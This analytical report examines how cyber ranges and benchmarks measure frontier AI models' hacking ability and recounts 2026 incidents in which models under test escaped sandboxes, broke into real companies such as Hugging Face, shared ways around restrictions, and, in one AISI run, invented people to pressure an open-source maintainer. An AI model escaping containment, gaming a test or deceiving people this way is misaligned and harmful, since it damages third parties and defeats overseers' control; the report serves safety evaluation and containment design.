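A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes AISI's finding that this version completed The Last Ones in six of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had meanwhile become the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives GPT-5.5's result as three in 10.

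The newer Mythos's lead of six successes to three is weak evidence that it is better, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. AISI would need about 40 attempts per model to reliably tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one, which could take up to four billion tokens per model. In a small test, the average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of successes because it also counts progress in failed attempts.

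Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, but AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network. In a long attack, one obstacle can often hide what a model might have done beyond it, whereas separate CTFs test each skill independently. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in three of 10 attempts, and The Decoder reports that no model had done so before.

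The token limit also affects how far apart models appear. The Decoder reports that on The Last Ones, older models such as GPT-4o stopped making progress early, while the newest ones improved steeply beyond a million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million. A developer that ran the same range with a low token limit could miss much of the difference between old and new models.

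Neither range had active defenders, and models weren't penalized for setting off security alerts, so AISI didn't claim that Mythos Preview could take over a well-defended network. AISI also predicted that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they wouldn't distinguish the strongest models from each other.

### Zero Energy

On December 1, 2026, AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which reports results from a harder range. The network has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route, whereas the builders of The Last Ones planted its weaknesses.

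Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Help Net Security, the network's protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, protective software on the computers, and separate account systems for offices, administrators and researchers. The NCSC's reviewers found no complete route to the goal, according to a summary cited in Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

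The model started on a Kali Linux machine connected to the network, but had no login details or internet access. AISI told it only its goal, which was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

| Model | Completed runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
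| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed for The Last Ones. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Chance is unlikely to explain results this consistent. But if the runs are independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 76%.

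Both Astra models formed hypotheses about how the protected services worked, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had never seen a model do this on its earlier ranges. A CTF can require this kind of research too, but its designer has usually made sure that the puzzle has a solution, which nobody had done for Zero Energy.

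The result also surprised AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. Its staff had tested many of these models on narrow tasks, but they may not have seen GPT-6.2 Astra's scores when they made the prediction. AISI spent five months building the range and tested Astra in mid-November. If it made the prediction near the start of that work, the mistake shows how fast models improved rather than how little could be learned from benchmark scores.

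### The conditions that favoured the models

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure ability but doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with the public versions. The range had automatic protection on its computers but no human or AI security team to investigate alerts and respond.

Some protections were missing for technical reasons. AISI turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it didn't work well in the simulated environment. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

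The most awkward problem was a misconfigured router, which let the models reach protected internal services from their starting machine without first taking over the company's outer computers. AISI, quoted by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, calls this "assumed compromise", meaning that the test began as if an intruder had already got in. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models can do inside such a network, but much weaker evidence of whether they could break in. AISI plans to correct the mistake and test models from starting points both outside and inside the network.

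Other differences from a real company's network are harder to judge. Zero Energy is small and lacks the cloud services that most organisations now rely on. It also has no real users and none of the neglected old systems that often give intruders an easy way in. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many working ones.

AISI calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. Better agent software, larger budgets or help from a skilled person could improve on them. That is a reasonable description of the models' general ability, but not of their success rate on the network AISI meant to build. With a working router and Credential Guard switched on, the same models might have succeeded less often.

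Sol's failures need similar caution. Infobae's *Dos modelos de OpenAI vulneraron solos una red simulada* (2026) reports AISI's view that Sol might solve the range with more time, more computing power or a different setup. Describing the results only as "never" or "always" also doesn't show how close Sol came. It may have been able to complete all but one difficult step.

The conditions may also explain why AISI and Irregular seem to disagree. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets, while AISI calls Zero Energy a hardened network. But Zero Energy had no Credential Guard, recent updates or security team, so it probably falls short of what Irregular means by "fully hardened".

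### Whether the results changed a decision

Models that scored similarly on isolated tasks performed differently on the ranges. For the OpenAI models, the isolated tasks in the table are Irregular's single-skill challenges in attacking networks and in finding and exploiting flaws.

| Model | Isolated tasks | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Cybench 100% | The Last Ones: average of 16 steps, never finished |
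| Claude Mythos Preview | Cybench 100% | The Last Ones: average of 22 steps, finished 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Networks 94%, flaws 85% | Zero Energy: never solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | Networks 100%, flaws 100% | Zero Energy: solved in every completed run |

Epoch AI recounts that Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that, when it announced the model, it also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI's results later gave outsiders, some of whom suspected exaggeration, independent evidence that the model was a real advance. That evidence was useful, but there is no sign that Anthropic would have acted differently without it.

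GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are a better test of whether a range can change a decision, because OpenAI rated Sol High and later rated Astra Critical. A developer with only Irregular's single-skill results would have seen a six-point difference between the models on networks and a 15-point difference on flaws. It could easily have concluded that Astra was somewhat better than Sol and needed the same protections. A result like Zero Energy's would have been a strong reason to reconsider.

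OpenAI didn't need that result, however. By September it had concluded from private benchmarks and expert-led attacks on a hardened browser and operating system that Astra was a significant advance on Sol. The attacks were more realistic than the benchmarks and influenced the rating, but they weren't range tests. A developer that already has experts attacking real software may learn less from a range test than a developer that relies on CTFs.

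Zero Energy filled a gap in the case for the Critical rating. OpenAI's definition of Critical has two conditions, and the examples OpenAI published in September gave less support to the one about new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. Zero Energy gave the models only a goal and left them to work out the attack. Its flaws as a test against hardened targets weaken the evidence, but it comes closer to testing this condition than any exploit benchmark.

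A range result can also justify fewer restrictions. GPT-5.2-Codex did well on isolated tasks but couldn't complete Irregular's long scenarios, and OpenAI rated it below High. If OpenAI had judged the model by its CTF performance alone, it might have imposed protections earlier. It is plausible that the failed scenarios decided the rating, but OpenAI hasn't said so.

*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), from the government agency NCSC, argues that AI progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations. The agency's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told British organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Such advice would be hard to base on CTF scores, because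 a CTF does not test how well a typical company network would withstand an attack.

None of these cases shows a capability gate missing a dangerous model, because Sol, Astra and Mythos Preview would all have scored above any sensible CTF cut-off. Testers have to try weaker models on cyber ranges too to find one that does badly on simple tasks but well on a range.

### AgentCyberRange and the gap between two kinds of task

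*AgentCyberRange*, a paper by Fudan University researchers, tested six models from six companies, some of them well behind the frontier. Each model worked in agent software such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. The tests covered 110 web flaws and eight networks, so the results can be used to compare attacks on one application with attacks across a network. The networks contain 156 machines, 43 of which lie on an attack path.

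The figures below are averages over three attempts without hints. Network scores are based on how many of the intended machines the model took over.

| Model | Web flaws exploited | Network targets taken over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 16.1% | 31.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 12.4% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.2% | 12.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 8.2% | 11.4% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 3.0% | 5.7% |

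GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were less than two flaws apart on the web tasks, but GPT-5.5 took more than twice as large a share of the network targets. A developer who ran only the web tasks would have had little warning of this gap. For the other models, the two sets of results broadly agreed. The weakest model on web flaws was also the weakest on networks, and no model with a low web score did well on the networks.

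Refusals make the comparison between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 less certain. Opus stopped 12 network runs for safety reasons, and its score excludes them. Three attempts at each of eight networks make 24 runs, so the score may be based on as few as 12.

The time limit may have mattered too. Runs were limited to two hours, and GLM-5.1's network runs averaged 111 minutes, so the limit probably cut many of them short. In AISI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest solution of Zero Energy took more than five hours. With a two-hour limit, AISI would have recorded a zero for all three of its models.

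Results also varied from one attempt to the next. On one network, GPT-5.5 tried a ready-made attack tool against a vulnerable service and failed, but in another attempt it wrote its own attack and gained control of the machine. Across three attempts, it gained control of 43.9% of the targets at least once, compared with an average of 31.7% per attempt.

The tests also revealed abilities that the scores don't reflect. Some models found flaws that weren't in the researchers' answer key, including previously unknown ones in popular software. The grading program gives no credit for a web flaw in an unexpected part of the application, so a model can find a more worrying flaw than the intended one and still score zero. A developer that looks only at the final percentage would miss these discoveries, as it would with a CTF.

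### RangeBench and the effect of hints

In *RangeFactory*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to build ranges automatically. The agents first attack publicly known flaws one at a time to find out what each gives an intruder, such as the ability to read files or run commands. They then combine three flaws so that each break-in makes the next one possible, and carry out the whole attack to check that it works. The resulting collection, RangeBench, contains 1,148 networks. Each of its 287 attack paths appears in four networks of different sizes, from about seven visible machines to about 50.

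The researchers tested four models with three levels of information. At the lowest level, the model got the goal and the address of the first machine. The middle level added a map of the network, and the highest level added the names of the relevant services and flaws and any login details the model needed.

| Model | Address and goal | With a network map | With known flaws and login details |
|---|---|---|---|
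| Kimi K3 | 15.4% | 20.1% | 55.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.8% | 14.9% | 41.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 8.1% | 11.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.5% | 6.6% | 23.5% |

The hints mattered more than the choice of model. GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the four models, did better with the most information than Kimi K3 did with the least. A 50% success rate in simulated attacks therefore means little unless the developer also says what it told the model, just as a Cybench score does without the mode used.

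How much information a test should give the models depends on the attacker it represents. An outsider choosing a target at random knows almost nothing about it, while a group that has studied a company for months may already know which old software it runs. The fullest information also names public flaws that the models may have read about in training. Some of the rise from 20.1% to 55.7% could therefore come from remembering those flaws, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of knowing where to look.

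Network size had a smaller effect, and the extra machines mostly made the attack slower. From the smallest networks to the largest, Kimi K3's success rate with full information fell from 60.8% to 50.2%, while the median number of actions it took rose from 104 to 177.

Each attack has three stages, so the results also show how many runs failed after a successful first break-in. With full information, Kimi K3 got through the first stage in 73.8% of runs, the second in 64.2% and the third in 55.7%. About a quarter of its runs that passed the first stage failed later, as did almost half of GPT-5.6 Luna's. A test that stopped after the first break-in would have overstated how often either model could complete an attack.

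But failures compounded less than they would have if the stages were independent. With a 73.8% chance of success at each stage, independent of the others, Kimi K3 would have completed only about 40% of the attacks. One explanation is that runs in which the model refuses, misunderstands the task or has trouble with its tools tend to fail at the start, so the remaining runs are more likely to succeed.

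The four models ranked in the same order at the first stage as at the last. A test with one flaw at a time would therefore have ranked them correctly, but it would have understated Kimi K3's lead over GPT-5.6 Luna, which grew from 1.7 times to 2.4 times. This is some evidence for using a simpler test to choose which models to test on a cyber range, though it covers only four models and one way of building attacks.

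On RangeBench, Kimi K3 could often get through three layers of a network when someone told it which old flaws to use. Yet it never gained full control of Chrome's V8 engine on ExploitBench and completed none of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges. A model could endanger a company that is slow to install updates without being able to defeat the best-protected software. A gate based only on very hard exploits could miss that danger, while an easier test of known flaws would probably reveal it.

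The scores have several weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues ran each model only once per condition and limited each run to an hour. They also counted refusals as failures, whereas the Fudan researchers excluded them. A model that refuses a third of the attacks it is asked to carry out and succeeds in 40% of the rest would score 40% under the Fudan rule and about 27% on RangeBench.

### How quickly ranges wear out

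Ranges can saturate just as benchmarks can. AISI had meant Zero Energy to remain a challenge for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Success rate on this range therefore can't distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI can still compare their speed and cost, and the newer model was nearly three times as fast. That comparison is useful when attackers have limited money or defenders need time to respond, but it doesn't show whether either model could break into a better-protected network.

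According to Infobae, AISI warned that at this rate, models may overtake new ranges before anyone finishes building them. Automation could speed up the building. RangeFactory takes an average of 16.2 minutes to set up a candidate range and run the first full check. But it keeps only ranges that an existing model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, can complete with detailed instructions, so it is better suited to producing many tests for ordinary models than one that the strongest models can't solve. Its attacks also follow a single path through known flaws, while Zero Energy was difficult because no one had laid out a path.

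A harder range would need defenders. Some of the *AgentCyberRange* networks have antivirus software, decoy services that expose intruders, or an AI agent that plays the defender and reacts to suspicious activity. The models could often change an attack to get past the antivirus software, but they repeatedly touched the decoys and left warnings in the logs. The score still counts each machine they took over, no matter how easy they were to detect. On a real network, a security team might have stopped them long before they took over those machines.

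Whether a model could evade a capable security team is also the largest gap in AISI's evidence. Haigh emphasised that Zero Energy doesn't show this, and he expected such attacks to be detectable if defenders reacted in time. The best available hint comes from Irregular's isolated challenges on evading detection, where GPT-6 Astra averaged 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. Astra was hardly better at these challenges, even though it solved Zero Energy every time and Sol never did.

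## The cost and danger of running realistic tests

A developer that tests every frontier model on a cyber range has to keep replacing the range, because the strongest models soon solve it. It also has to let models attack targets with their usual safeguards switched off. Both are reasons to limit realistic tests. The second looked much stronger after several companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models under test had broken into other organisations' systems, although the most serious of these break-ins began with a benchmark rather than a range.

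### Building, running and reviewing

How long it takes to build a range depends mostly on whether people have to design it. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy. RangeFactory, the system that automatically builds RangeBench's ranges, starts with ready-made environments that each contain one publicly known flaw. Jiang and colleagues started with 257 of these, and their agents successfully attacked 239. RangeFactory then checked 23,789 ways to combine the flaws and rejected 92% without building anything. It set up the remaining 1,840 networks, and an agent completed the planned attack on 1,148.

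Setup and a first check took an average of 16.2 minutes per network, so the whole batch needed about 500 hours of machine time, or 26 minutes for each range that passed. These figures exclude the earlier work on single flaws and any repeated checks. In an independent audit of 150 finished ranges, the flaw still behaved as it originally had in 146. Automation therefore removes most of the work of building ranges that combine known flaws, but much less of the work for a range like Zero Energy, which has no planned route.

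Computing for tests on a range costs less than one might expect. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy is $168 per run, so 12 runs cost about $2,000. That is a quarter of the earlier estimate for thirty full runs of Cybench with the most expensive model on the Princeton leaderboard. The models and dates differ, but computing cost is a poor reason to prefer the benchmark.

The cost of expert review is harder to estimate, and neither AISI nor Anthropic gives a figure for it. It may well be the largest of the three costs because the records are long. Anthropic reports that each run in which a Claude model broke into real systems involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. If a specialist needed only two hours to study each run, reviewing 122 runs would take about six working weeks.

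Software can read some of the test transcripts. Anthropic first used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts for break-ins, but the search missed a group of transcripts, including one that recorded a break-in. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of work, using a filter to pick out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for Claude to review. No team of people could have read that many, but the first search shows the risk of relying on an AI reviewer alone.

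### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype on ExploitGym, which seemed the best remaining benchmark for deciding when the strongest models need realistic tests. OpenAI (2026) describes the test environment as highly isolated, with no direct internet access. The models could install software only through an internal service, but they found a previously unknown flaw in it and used it to reach the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of its production systems, apparently just to cheat on the test.

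OpenAI had several warnings. It says in its technical report that a monitoring tool flagged an ExploitGym run on June 27, and that on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, responders discovered that agents had taken control of the internal service. They shut down the compromised copy and blocked the routes they knew about. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again. OpenAI linked its models to the break-in on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

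The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three organisations during CTF challenges built by Irregular. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The models used simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. One reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data, and another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the break-ins. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

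Anthropic calls these tests CTFs, but each flag was on another machine in a fictional organisation's network, so the tests were closer to small cyber ranges than to Cybench's puzzles.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted two cyber ranges. AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

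Nine of those 10 runs used Claude Mythos 5 (21% of its 43 runs) and one used GPT-5.6 Sol (3% of its 35). The other five models did not do this in any of their 44 runs. The runs weren't independent, however, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Meta and Google had similar trouble in tests by Irregular. Gold (2026), in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, quotes Meta as saying that a misconfiguration had given its Muse Spark model internet access. Irregular called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, so the test was probably a similar CTF, although neither company named the test.

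In Google's case, which dates from May, Gemini had to retrieve information from a fictional company that shared its name with a real one. It entered the real company's service and also got into two other companies' systems. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed the incident in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, likewise attributes the break-ins to a misconfiguration by the testing partner. The task again resembles a CTF with a fictional target, but the reports don't specify its type.

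| Tester | Kind of test | Internet access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Benchmark (ExploitGym) | Blocked, but the models got around the block | Break-in at Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, with Irregular | CTFs in simulated networks | Open by mistake | Four incidents, three of them disclosed in July |
| AISI | Two cyber ranges | Open on purpose | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Meta, with Irregular | Not named, probably a CTF | Open by mistake | Break-in at one company |
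| Google, with Irregular | Not named, fictional target | Open by mistake | Break-ins at three companies |

Hugging Face reported its intrusion before anyone had publicly connected it with OpenAI, and AISI has no model to sell. These facts are hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the incidents were a stunt to show off powerful new products.

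### How much of the danger comes from realism

OpenAI's accident happened while the company was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model tries to exploit one flaw at a time. The test environment was meant to be sealed. Cancelling range tests but keeping benchmarks would not have prevented the accident, so realism can't fully explain it.

Benchmarks also carry a risk of escape, because developers run them so many times. If each run independently had a 0.1% chance of an escape, 12 runs on a range would have a 1.2% chance of at least one, while a single attempt at each of ExploitGym's 898 tasks would have a 59% chance. Even if each range run were ten times as risky, the 12 runs would have only an 11% chance.

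Tasks that a model can't solve add to the danger. In OpenAI's tests, no model produced a correct answer to 198 of ExploitGym's tasks. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an improvised message board, where they shared ways around the restrictions. AISI reports that a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without leaving the scope of the exercise, but that agents also misbehaved in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. As developers replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, they will probably give models more impossible tasks by accident.

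Realism did contribute in the other cases. AISI allowed internet access to make its test more realistic, and Claude and Gemini both attacked real companies that shared a name with a fictional target. Testers could avoid some of these mix-ups by checking that invented names don't belong to real companies. A more basic problem is that a model can use a simulation's realism to justify treating the real world as part of the exercise.

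In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values, because the models had said they were in a simulation. It withdrew that judgement in a later assessment. Researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An accurate description of the test environment is therefore useful, but it can't replace a barrier between the model and real systems.

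The missing safeguards mattered too. Testers switch safeguards off to measure a model's full ability, but they may not need to switch off all of them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave its models the instructions and agent software of Codex, its programming product, and they attacked out-of-scope infrastructure less than 1% as often as without them. An instruction to stay within bounds doesn't necessarily stop a model from attacking its assigned target, but a developer would have to check whether it also lowers the score.

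A developer deciding whether a test is worthwhile should include the expected cost of an accident in the test's price. In the earlier invented example, a 1% chance of a $20 million accident would raise the price from $0.5 million to $0.7 million. The developer would then test only models with at least a 1.75% chance of being dangerous, instead of 1.25%. But the benchmark's price should also include the expected cost of accidents, so the risk of accidents doesn't necessarily favour the cheaper test.

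### Measurements that did not shape the containment

Critics say the testers should have seen this coming from their own results. In *It was in the system card*, the blogger onyxdigital points to AISI's judgement, published on July 24, that Mythos 5 and two other Claude models could attack small, weakly secured company networks once inside them. The next day, agents in AISI's own tests began to act against real targets. The agents had internet access, and the developers' cyber filters were off. The blogger thinks the measurements were excellent but that nobody used them when deciding on containment.

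The timing supports the charge against AISI better than the one against Anthropic. AISI must have known its results before it published them. Anthropic's break-ins began in January and had all happened by July 24, so a document published that day couldn't have prevented them. The published ability also matches the harm less closely than the blogger suggests, because AISI had measured attacks on networks, whereas the worst agent in its incident tried to deceive people. Still, anyone who learns that a model can take over a small network should reconsider giving it an open internet connection.

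Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, a review of the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, argues that a benchmark score measures how a model performed under fixed conditions but not the containment around it. Siddik wants evaluators to treat the test environment as part of the security boundary. Before a run, they would list every tool, password and network path the agent can reach, test those paths, and decide who may stop the run.

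AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

Anthropic did react to what it had measured. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in April, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. But "what this work missed was evaluations," the company admits, especially those run by outside partners.

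Irregular defended the tests. Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code* quotes a statement in which the company said that as models become more capable, they need more sophisticated and "more carefully controlled" test environments, and that the problems the tests uncover show the need for rigorous testing. This is a fair argument for testing but a weak defence of these particular tests, since the break-ins came from a setup error and not from anything the testers set out to measure.

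### Letting a score set the containment

A developer could use a benchmark score to decide both whether a model takes a further test and how strictly to contain it beforehand. The scheme below is an invented example.

| What the developer knows | Containment for the next run |
|---|---|
| The model and its predecessor solve only a few easy CTFs | Sandbox without internet access, with logs that staff read afterwards |
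| Either one solves a good share of a public CTF suite | Stronger isolation, a second independent network block and live monitoring that can end a run |
| Either one builds working attacks on real software, or the developer can't rule this out | All of the above, and a supervised attempt by the model to break out before the test begins |

The cut-offs for containment can be lower than the cut-off for a range test. A developer that contains a harmless model too strictly loses some convenience and research time, but it doesn't need a team of specialists for every model. A low cut-off also fits the evidence, because Claude broke into real organisations with basic techniques that a model could master long before it solved expert-level puzzles. Public CTF suites detect that level of skill reasonably well. Saturation does little harm here, since the developer only needs to know that the model is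 above the cut-off.

The score arrives too late to guide containment for the benchmark run itself. OpenAI's models escaped while they were taking the benchmark. Their predecessors in the same research environment had caused trouble earlier, during training unrelated to hacking. In May, an agent that couldn't open the files for a spreadsheet task tried to get onto the internet, and by May 26 other agents had succeeded. This is why the table includes the predecessor's score. A developer has to base containment for a first run on what it expects the model to do, and should loosen containment only after the model scores low on a test that gave it good tools and enough attempts.

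A hacking score is also a poor guide to what a model is inclined to do. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident in which the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although Mythos 5.1 was better than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws. Even 30% is much too high to justify weaker containment, so for now developers should base containment on a model's ability and not rely on its good behaviour.

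OpenAI came close to such a rule in August, when internal evaluations of Astra led it to tighten its test environments before it had settled the model's rating. Anthropic's new rules instead apply to every organisation that tests the company's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards, whatever the model scores. For a company at the frontier, a rule that ignores scores is simpler and safer, because all its new models would fall in the bottom row of the table anyway. A score is more useful to developers of smaller models, because it can justify either paying for strict containment or doing without it.

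### Pauses and new rules

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on July 23, the day it began its review. It resumed internal tests after a brief pause. By August 31, it had let outside partners resume testing its unreleased models, so outside testing stopped for at most 39 days. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym runs on July 20 and blocked the benchmark altogether. Five days later, it stopped all training and use of the research prototype. It acknowledged that the stricter controls would slow its research.

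Partners that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced safeguards now have to use a hardened sandbox with no internet access by default, and verify it before every evaluation. They should first have the model try to break out under close supervision. They also have to confirm that each challenge has a solution, and write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment that may be false. A monitor must follow each run and end it if the model goes out of scope.

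OpenAI requires high-risk code to run in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. These runs may not reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a tightly controlled service that supplies stored pages. AISI no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests, so staff have to justify each exception. It is also introducing live monitoring and checks that tasks can be solved in the intended way.

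OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI's staff did get an alert in June and let the run continue, so the required response to an alert matters as much as how quickly it arrives. Under the new rule, on-call teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

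Monitors can make the same mistake as the model they watch. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But one set of monitors that reads a model's reasoning after the run would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they accepted the model's insistence that everything was simulated.

The new rules make realistic tests less like real attacks, though perhaps only slightly. Zero Energy, which AISI used in November, gave the models no internet access and was still AISI's most informative range. The requirement that every task have a known solution is harder to reconcile with realism. RangeFactory meets it automatically because it keeps only networks that an agent has already beaten. But nobody could have confirmed that Zero Energy met it until a model succeeded, and a search for unknown flaws in current software can't meet it. In such tests,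 a model may well conclude that it can succeed only by leaving the test environment, so the developer has to rely on its strictest containment.
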